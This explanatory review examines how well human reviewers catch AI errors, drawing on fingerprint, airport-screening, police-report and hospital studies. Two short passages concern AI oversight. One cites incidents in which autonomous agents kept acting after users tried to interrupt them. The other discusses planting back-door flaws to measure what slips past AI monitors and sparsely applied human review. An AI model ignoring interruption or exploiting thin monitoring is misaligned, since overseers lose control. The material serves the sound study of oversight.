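# Do Human Reviewers Catch AI Errors? Evidence from Field Trials

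## What it means to catch an AI error, and how it is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has already marked, or a lawyer reads a brief that a chatbot drafted. The organisation relies on that person to notice the system's errors. Studies of how often people notice them count different things, so it is easy to compare two figures that do not measure the same behaviour.

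Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

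The meaning of "effective" oversight is still open in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is demanding because someone has to measure that impact. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily do so.

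Courts and AI companies also rely on human review. In March 2026 the New York courts adopted a model rule, which individual judges may choose to adopt, requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it first. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that such rules presuppose evidence on how often the tools fail and how detectable the failures are, and that this evidence does not exist for legal work. AI companies tell users to double-check answers, and plans for scalable oversight (methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous to check unaided) also need human judgement at some point. But as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

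### From noticing an error to preventing the harm

Suppose an AI system drafts a letter to a patient and gets a dose wrong. The doctor may notice that the dose looks odd, reject the draft, and correct the dose before the patient takes the drug. Studies often combine noticing, rejecting, correcting and acting in time into one figure, although a reviewer can succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between monitoring a system and intervening in it. Monitoring depends on having the right information and reading it correctly, while intervening takes authority, skill and an action that is still available. A reviewer without permission to override the system can therefore notice an error but not stop it from taking effect.

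Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, recorded two of these steps separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores for the same videos. The researchers had deliberately replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones, known as planted errors. The experts marked clear disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. But they changed their own scores about as often after seeing a planted error (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that detection does not imply revision. A simpler reading is that an expert who has already scored the video and thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep her own score. Counting only revisions would therefore have shown very little about whether the experts noticed the errors.

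People can also reject a wrong output for the wrong reason. A reviewer who distrusts everything will reject some bad outputs without finding their faults, and so cannot fix them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models were the overseers, therefore separately counts "right-reason" hits, where the overseer names the requirement that the output broke.

Timing matters most when the AI system acts by itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents by whether anyone noticed the error, whether there was still time to stop the action, whether the attempt to stop it worked, and whether those affected could undo the damage. In 114 of the 152 incidents with less autonomous systems, the error was in a finished output that looked like a correct one. In 17 of the 42 incidents with more autonomous systems, the system carried on after the user had tried to interrupt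 it. These figures cover only recorded failures, so they can't be used to calculate how often review succeeds.

### Five rates and one worked example

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She flags 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Getting these counts requires the ground truth, the right answer for each output, established independently of both the AI and the reviewer.

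| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs that the reviewer flags or corrects before they take effect, as a share of wrong outputs | 30 / 50 = 60% |
| False alarm rate | Correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes, as a share of correct outputs | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Override rate | Outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly, as a share of all outputs | 125 / 1,000 = 12.5% |
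| Escape rate | Outputs that are wrong and pass review, as a share of all outputs | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Overrides that are right | Wrong outputs among those the reviewer overrides | 30 / 125 = 24% |
| Accuracy without review | Correct outputs if everyone accepts everything | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Accuracy with review | Correct outputs if every flag reverses the output | (855 + 30) / 1,000 = 88.5% |

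The last two rows show that this reviewer catches most of the errors but leaves the final work worse than it would be without her review. Because the base rate of errors is low, with 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, a false alarm rate of only 10% creates 95 new mistakes, while her catches remove 30. The calculation assumes yes-or-no outputs, where reversing a correct answer makes it wrong, and treats all mistakes as equally bad. If letting an error through is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as reversing a correct output (95 divided by 30), her review is worth having. Where a flag leads only to a second look, a false alarm takes up some staff time but does little other harm.

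Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate. If 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches all 50 errors but wrongly reverses 115 correct outputs ends at 88.5% accuracy, and so does one who catches no errors and wrongly reverses 65 correct outputs.

The override rate has the same weakness. A reviewer with 125 overrides may have found every error and added 75 false alarms, or may have objected to 125 correct outputs and missed every error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the rate's one good use. If the machine has a known error rate above zero and the operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. But a healthy-looking override rate doesn't show that the operator is catching errors, since it is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%.

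Escapes, the errors that reviewers miss, are the hardest quantity for an organisation to see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an institution with *V* outputs, an error probability *p* and a detection probability *d*, which observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). For example, a reviewer might catch 30 errors and miss 20. If the volume doubles and she keeps up the same standard, she catches 60 and misses 40, but her managers see only that catches have gone up. Her standard may well fall under the heavier load. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who have fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less valid on average.

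### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

One reviewer may catch more AI errors than another because they are better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or only because they object more readily. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signal from noise, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as the framework for studying how people detect AI errors, including unfair outputs.

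The theory supposes that each output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and it follows from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

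Here *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the example this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A value of zero would mean that she cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. (The formula assumes that both groups follow normal curves of equal width, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates.)

Suppose the reviewer's manager tells her to be more sceptical. She lowers her threshold for flagging an error, and her catch rate rises from 60% to 80%. If her sensitivity stays the same, her false alarm rate also rises, from 10% to about 24%. A study that reports only a catch rate therefore can't show whether reviewers are good at telling errors from correct output or simply flag more of what they see. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) observes that tests of skill with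 AI reward suspicion if they score only the errors caught.

Peh and colleagues also give the formula for the best threshold. A reviewer should object when her impression is more probable for a wrong output than for a correct one by at least this factor:

(share correct / share wrong) × (stakes on a correct output / stakes on a wrong output)

The stakes for a given kind of output, correct or wrong, are what the reviewer gains by judging it rightly plus what she loses by judging it wrongly. With 5% errors and equal stakes, the factor is 19, a very high bar for objecting. A reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 who followed it would catch only about one error in eight and raise accuracy from 95% to roughly 95.3%. A low catch rate can therefore reflect a sensible policy rather than laziness when errors are rare and hard to see. The reviewer in the example objects at a factor of about 2.2, which is right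 only if the stakes on a wrong output are nearly nine times those on a correct one.

When a test includes only a few planted errors, a reviewer may catch them all, and a catch rate of 100% makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

### Automation bias

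Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Its two forms are commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on whether people notice when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. In a simple flight simulation, 80 undergraduates responded to gauges and map positions, and half had an aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges themselves. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the gauges were always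 right. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Overall, students with the aid still performed better, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical task in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for invented patients, and in each case one drug was dangerous. When the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one, students missed the danger in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%. With no software checking for errors, those figures were 49.1% and 7.4%.

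Students working unaided missed about half the dangerous drugs, so the faulty software accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 77.8% miss rate. The rest reflects the difficulty of the task. A low catch rate by itself does not prove automation bias. Separating that bias from task difficulty requires a comparison with unaided work.

Omissions in AI-written text pose a further problem. Williams notes that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing on the page points to a controlling case that the tool left out. To find that case, the lawyer has to redo the research.

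### What each kind of study can identify

To compute a catch rate, researchers must know which outputs were wrong. They can plant errors, or they can wait for natural errors, which the AI system makes in ordinary use, and identify them afterwards. To learn what caused the rate, they also need a comparison group.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide which outputs are wrong and who gets an aid, so cause and effect are clear, but the numbers are hard to apply to real work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5%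 when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. According to the review, the study has strong internal validity, but its figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Readers may also respond differently when three suggestions in ten are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

An overt workplace experiment is closer to real work. Professionals do a realistic task from their own trade, and the researchers randomise, for instance, who receives faulty advice. This shows how people with expertise respond. But the participants know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than usual (the Hawthorne effect).

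Covert field experiments test reviewers during their ordinary work, without their knowledge. Researchers insert errors at random into the material reviewers check each day. The share that reviewers flag is the catch rate under normal conditions, at least for the types of error planted.

Organisations sometimes randomise which staff, sites or weeks get an AI tool. This kind of randomised rollout measures how the person and tool together affect final results, which is often what a hospital or business most wants to know, but it rarely yields a catch rate. If patients do better on the wards with AI, the staff may have caught many errors, or the AI may have made few. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the ground truth for individual outputs.

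In a natural experiment, an accident or a rule assigns the conditions instead of a researcher. For example, a software fault might show some staff wrong scores for a time. The conclusion is only as strong as the argument that the fault was unrelated to the cases it affected. A plain before-and-after comparison is weaker. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a study of doctors whose unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% to 22% after long use of AI during colonoscopies. Van Zyl takes this as evidence of lost skill. It may be, but a change in patients or workload between the two periods could also have contributed, and the study measured how well doctors worked without AI rather than whether they caught its errors.

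An audit re-checks a sample of outputs that have already passed through review. It does not identify causes, but it can measure real rates in a live service, provided that the auditors keep the AI's original version and sample both the outputs that reviewers accepted and those they changed. The sample has to be large. In the worked example, 20 of the 875 accepted outputs are wrong, so an auditor who re-checks 100 of them should expect to find two or three errors. Auditors also need to judge independently, because an auditor who reads the AI's answer first is open to the same bias as the reviewer. This is harder to arrange than it looks. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments, and the team had to repeat its analysis against the experts' blind scores.

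## Tests hidden in routine work

Some professions already hide test cases in their ordinary work. Radiology researchers have mixed mammograms of known cancers into routine readings, and some crime laboratories give their own staff mock cases. But the closest published test of people checking a machine's suggestions is a fifteen-year-old fingerprint study.

### Fingerprint examiners and the computer's ranking

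When investigators find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) can search a database for similar prints and list them in order of similarity, each with a score. A human examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. They wrote the report for the US National Institute of Justice and published the work as a journal article in 2012.

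The 23 examiners all did casework in forensic laboratories and could testify as experts in court. The researchers chose 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, because context sways people more when the images are poor. They searched for each print among the fingerprints of just over 3,000 people to get a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They made five versions of each list. One left out the true match, and the others placed it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Each examiner received one version at random.

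The examiners received the lists through their remote casework software and took them for real cases. They had to judge every candidate on a list, even after finding a match, and call each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, so stopping early cannot explain any missed low-ranked match.

The examiners worked through 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match, so about half the lists held one. Dror and Wertheim had wanted most lists to hold none, since real searches usually find no match. The examiners therefore saw far more matches than they would in their normal work.

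AFIS ranks candidates but never declares a match, so it errs by placing the true match low on the list or leaving it out. If the match is low, an examiner catches the error by identifying it despite its rank. If the match is missing, the correct response is to identify nobody. If the match is first, AFIS made no error, and an examiner who misses it has made her own mistake. The overall miss rate combines these cases, so it does not show how often examiners failed to catch AFIS's errors.

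The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4%. They wrongly excluded 273 and called 229 inconclusive. The table shows the misses by position, with counts calculated from the percentages in the report.

| Position of the true match | True matches | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
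| Last | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

The differences between positions are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). Examiners missed 28.6% of the matches that were not ranked first, 2.4 percentage points more than when the match was ranked first. If each comparison is independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 points fewer misses to about 6.5 points more. Bad ranking may have had no effect on misses, or it may have raised the miss rate by several points.

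Most of the misses had some cause other than the match's position in the list. Dror and Wertheim write that position contributed to the 27.4% miss rate, but their own counts show that it can't have contributed much. If examiners had missed matches at every position at the rate for first place, they would have missed about 480 instead of 502. They found about 74% of matches when the ranking was right, and about 71% when the match was in the bottom half of the list, where the ranking was clearly wrong. The task itself was hard, as it was for the medical students who missed dangerous drugs even without software. Some of the inconclusive verdicts may even have been reasonable. The ground truth establishes which finger left the print, but examiners still have to judge whether a smudged print holds enough detail to decide.

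The examiners were also very cautious. They missed more than a quarter of the true matches but wrongly declared a match for fewer than one in a thousand of the other prints. In signal detection terms, they set a high threshold for declaring a match, as one would expect when a false identification can help convict an innocent person.

#### Quick comparisons and false identifications

Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was first than when the same print was lower down. Misses were also more common in shorter comparisons. In quick comparisons, examiners missed the match more often when it was not first, but position made little difference in slow ones (*p* = 0.007 for this interaction).

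Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that the ranking biases examiners who work fast. That is plausible, but less well supported than the experiment's other findings, because they randomised position but not time. Examiners chose how long to spend, and the time they took depended on position. An examiner may have moved on quickly because the print looked hopeless. Dror and Wertheim accept that they cannot tell whether haste caused the errors.

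Examiners rarely matched a print to the wrong person. They made 49 of these false identifications, or about one for every 75 lists. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked two or more identifications on the same list, although everyone knew that at most one could be right. Dror and Wertheim treat these 37 as probable clerical slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which leaves 12. They report both figures because excluding the 37 is contentious, since a slip can come from inattention, which the ranking may have caused.

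The false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list, with or without the probable slips. This may reflect deference to the machine, or it may be because the top candidates were the most similar to the crime-scene print, and similar prints are easier to confuse. Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity cannot explain the false identifications made when the true match was lower on the same list. That does not quite follow, since an examiner may mistake a close lookalike for the real match whatever its rank. There were four such errors in the 20-candidate lists, and all four were probable slips.

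The small database also limits how well the figure of 49 generalizes. The rate of false identifications could be higher in a national system, because a search of tens of millions of people is more likely than a search of 3,000 to turn up a stranger with a remarkably similar print. This happened after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when a large search led the FBI to the wrong man.

#### Two further experiments with altered scores

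The second and third experiments used new prints and the same covert method. In the second, the researchers raised the high similarity scores and lowered the low ones on some lists. On some lists they also shuffled the prints, so that a candidate's rank and score no longer reflected how similar it was. In the third, they combined these changes and placed the true match at chosen positions.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
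|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | Position of the match | Scores and order | Scores, order and position |
| True matches | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| Share missed | 27.4% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| Average effect of ranking on misses | None detected | More misses on shuffled lists | None detected |

In the second experiment, shuffling the lists raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (*p* = 0.004), while stretching the scores made no significant difference. The true match had an average score of 1,539 on the shuffled lists, compared with 2,936 on the lists in their original order, so shuffling made the right print look like a poor candidate. This is the best evidence in the report that a wrong ranking makes examiners miss a match. The false identifications again clustered near the top of the lists, although there were too few to analyse the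 shuffled lists separately.

The third experiment did not confirm the effect. Order, scores and position each had no significant average effect on misses, and position no longer changed how long examiners looked. When Dror and Wertheim fitted a model that allowed these factors to interact, its main effects were "in the opposite direction to our predictions". The evidence from the three experiments that ranking causes misses is therefore mixed. The miss rate fell from 27.4% to 15.6%, but the prints were new each time, and a change in their difficulty could account for the whole drop, so neither figure can be treated as the general rate for fingerprint examiners.

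No group of examiners worked from lists they knew were in random order, so the study can't measure how much examiners relied on the ranking in general. Its great strength is that professionals made more than 160,000 judgements in what they believed was casework, and the researchers knew the correct answer for each one.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports plant test items on a far larger scale. During live screening, a technology called Threat Image Projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other banned items into the images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

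When a security officer, or screener, suspects a banned item, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. A screener who misses a projected item also gets a message. The system records each hit and miss, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

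Screeners know about the programme but not which bags carry a projection, so the experiment is only partly covert. Because the programme gives constant feedback, it also trains screeners while measuring their performance. Airports want this training because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see, and screeners would otherwise almost never see a bomb.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. On average, screeners detected less than 90% of them for the first two and a half years, but the detection rate rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise images they had seen before. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a similar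 figure for a large European airport, where screeners missed about 12% of projected items.

These figures probably overstate the screeners' performance. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, management also recruited people to carry real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these nearly 1,200 covert tests, a lower rate than for projections.

One possible reason is that some projections look fake. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues found flaws like these in about one image in six. They then showed 600 of the airport's projected images to 83 professional screeners in a simulated task. Items at odd angles were easier to spot, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles,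 the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Visible flaws therefore explain about one percentage point of the gap between projections and real items. The rest may be because the items in the covert tests were harder to find.

Even so, a screener whose detection rate for projections was one standard deviation above average had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test. A planted test can therefore show who catches more, even if it overstates how much people catch in real work. An organisation could use such a test to compare teams or track changes over time, while treating the absolute figure with caution.

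Scoring one person reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. At that level, about 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them, and the rest was noise. That is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections. This airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 7,400 bags to see 214 projections. Planting a handful of errors per reviewer each year is therefore enough to estimate how a department performs, but reveals very little about any one reviewer.

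The airport data also have no usable false alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were correct, for instance because a passenger had packed too much liquid. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate the screeners' sensitivity. The solution is to show screeners complete images of bags known to be safe and count how often they reject them. Some systems for checked baggage can do this.

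Researchers have also used projection data to study working conditions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and kept falling as the shift continued.

Feedback can also mislead a screener. If she flags a bag and the system reports that it contains no projection, she may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real items.

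Threat Image Projection tests human search, which is its main limitation as evidence on whether people catch AI errors. The screener looks for a weapon in an X-ray image and has no AI output to accept or reject. The machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automated explosive detection. A closer parallel would use a scanner that raises its own alarms. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan for testing projection on one of these, the CTX 5000, which automatically detects explosives in checked baggage and leaves a person to separate real threats from innocent bags. Their plan contains no results.

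### Absurd sentences in AI-drafted police reports

One commercial product plants errors in a generative model's output during live work. Draft One, from the American police technology company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to write a first draft of the police report. The officer must correct the draft, add anything missing, and sign a statement that the report matches what he remembers.

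According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, a police department can turn on a setting that inserts "obvious errors" throughout the draft. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network is made up of highly trained squirrels. In another, a game of rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate. The errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview. The officer can't submit the report or copy the text until all of them are removed.

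The setting cannot produce a catch rate by itself because it blocks any report that still contains an absurd sentence, so officers appear to catch 100% of them. A more useful figure would be how often officers first try to submit a report with an absurd sentence still in it. Axon's guide lists the Draft One events that its logs record, including requests for drafts, signed statements and changes to settings, but it does not list failed submissions. Neither Axon nor any police department appears to have published a catch rate for the inserted sentences.

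Few departments may be using the setting that inserts errors. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." The Campbell Police Department in California released a picture of its settings to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF describes the selected options as a standard statement for officers to sign, a standard footer and the use of spoken notes. Inserted errors are not among them, though one department's settings are little evidence of what other departments use.

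Axon presents the setting as a way to make officers read. In *Axon's Report Generator* (Police Magazine, 2024), its product manager said the company wanted "enough friction points" for officers to take each step seriously. Another friction point is a minimum amount of editing, which a department can set at between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts towards the minimum. Like an override rate, the minimum doesn't show whether officers changed the parts that were wrong. In a 2025 investigation, EFF also reported a bug that let officers get round these friction points on at least three occasions.

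At the time of that investigation, nobody could measure how often officers corrected the model's own errors either, because Draft One did not keep its original drafts. Once an officer closed the window, only the final text remained, with no record of which words came from the model. In response to new laws requiring original drafts to be kept, Axon announced an option to store them from December 2025, which is off by default. It saves the draft before the absurd sentences are added, so it cannot be used to measure how well officers spot them. But a department that turns it on could check the original drafts and final reports against the body-camera footage and count how many of the model's own errors its officers had corrected.

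#### Why spotting an absurd sentence proves so little

Anyone who reads a sentence about trained squirrels in a burglary report will know it doesn't belong there, even without having been at the scene, watched the footage or learned anything about the law. An officer who leaves the sentence in almost certainly didn't read that part of the draft, but removing it shows only that he read that sentence.

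The mistakes that matter in a police report look like ordinary sentences. A suspect might say "yeah" every few seconds to show that he is listening, and EFF asks whether a model might write this up as agreement, or even as a confession. That sentence would be grammatical, relevant and believable, so the officer would have to compare it with the recording or with a clear memory of the conversation to catch the error. But Stanley warns that reading an AI version of events can reshape what an officer remembers.

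An absurd sentence differs so much from normal text that even reviewers who flag very little will almost always catch it. A plausible mistake looks much like a correct sentence, so many reviewers who would delete every absurd one will let it through. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI in general, saying that users easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. Officers who know about the setting may also skim each draft for something silly, delete it, and feel that they have finished the review.

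A police department still has a reason to choose absurd errors. A planted reference to a squirrel would embarrass the officer if it reached court but would be unlikely to mislead anyone, while a planted false confession could send someone to prison. The airport system can use realistic items because it removes the projected weapon before the screener clears the bag. A department that wanted to plant realistic errors would need an equally dependable way to remove them.

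### The missing trial on generative AI

No one appears to have published a trial that covertly plants plausible errors in a generative model's output during live work and counts how many the human reviewers catch. The fingerprint study used a similar method, but its machine only ranked candidates. Draft One does generate text, but the errors planted in it are not plausible ones.

In 2026, researchers planted errors in text to test AI reviewers rather than human ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors placed in scientific papers, ten to a paper. The first set was too basic to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one, because the AI models caught nearly every error immediately. Some of the harder errors involved deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*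 (2026) grades its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant and includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. Neither method requires the reviewer to be an AI. A trial with human reviewers could use the same grading and clean copies, and would then show how subtle an error must be before people miss it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) goes further by recommending that AI companies make the results of such tests public. Companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the work of their AI agents, then publish the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This share is 100% minus the catch rate for the whole system of checks.

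A single detection rate for the whole system would be a poor measure of its human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* includes an estimate of 50 to 100 million agent transcripts a week, of which humans review between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or about 50 transcripts. At that rate, a planted flaw would almost never reach a person unless an AI monitor had flagged it first, so the result would depend almost entirely on the monitors. To learn whether human reviewers catch AI errors, a company would also have to report how often reviewers found the planted flaw in a transcript they looked at.

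## Hospital trials of AI drafts and AI readings

Hospitals are a good place to study natural errors. Language models now write first drafts of visit notes and discharge papers, and a doctor checks and signs each one. If the hospital keeps the drafts, researchers can compare them with the signed versions and with the patients' records.

### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

The most direct evidence on generative AI comes from a trial in a paediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, reports that the researchers randomised 153 children who were going home. One group had discharge documents assembled from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician reviewed and signed. The analysis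 covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI-drafted documents.

Unsupported additions and wrong expansions, two kinds of error in the drafts, had very different outcomes. An unsupported addition is a statement the model added without evidence. A wrong expansion occurs when the model spells out a doctor's shorthand incorrectly. For example, "PE" can stand for physical examination or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

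| Type of error | Errors in the drafts | Errors that clinicians removed or corrected | Catch rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The intervals, calculated by Wilson's method (a standard one for proportions), are wide because there were only 22 errors of each kind. The method also treats each error as independent of the others, but a careful clinician probably catches several and a hurried one misses several, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates.

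Pooling the two kinds gives a catch rate of 55%, which doesn't describe either of them. A pooled rate also depends on the mix of errors, so a hospital that tracked only that rate could think its doctors had become careless when its documents had improved. If a later version of the model stopped inventing statements but still misread abbreviations, the pooled catch rate would fall from 55% to 27%, even though the number of missed errors would fall from 20 to 16.

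Yesil argues that doctors easily spot claims that the chart does not support but skim past plausible expansions of jargon. This makes sense because a doctor who has just examined a child knows what did not happen, and a wrong expansion appears where she expects a medical term. But some clinicians may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it did no harm. Comparing a draft with its final version cannot show whether the clinician missed an error or chose to leave it.

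No discrepancy in the final physician-facing records of either group was rated seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but 58 AI-drafted cases are too few to rule out rare serious discrepancies, because finding none in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The researchers randomised the drafting method, not the errors. The trial can therefore show how AI drafting affected its main outcome, families' understanding of the discharge information. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10), so AI drafting made no detectable difference. Both catch rates are non-randomised observations from the AI group, since the template group had no AI errors to catch. If the wrong expansions happened to fall in busier shifts or longer documents, that would account for part of the gap between the two rates. To find out, researchers would have to plant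 both kinds of error at random.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but corrected only 24 errors of these two kinds. Those corrections were in at most 24 drafts, so at least half of the edited drafts contained only other changes, such as rewording or corrections of other mistakes. The false alarm rate is unknown because nobody counted how often clinicians changed something that was already right.

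### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review makes a meaningful difference, cutting clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The original study does not show that a doctor checking a machine's draft has this effect, which would be far better than the result in the children's emergency department.

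Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, which a professional transcriptionist edited before the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared these versions with their own transcript of each recording, which they made by replaying the audio at different speeds and checking unclear passages against the medical record. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's future care, whether directly or through billing or a lawsuit.

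| Version of the note | Errors of any kind | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

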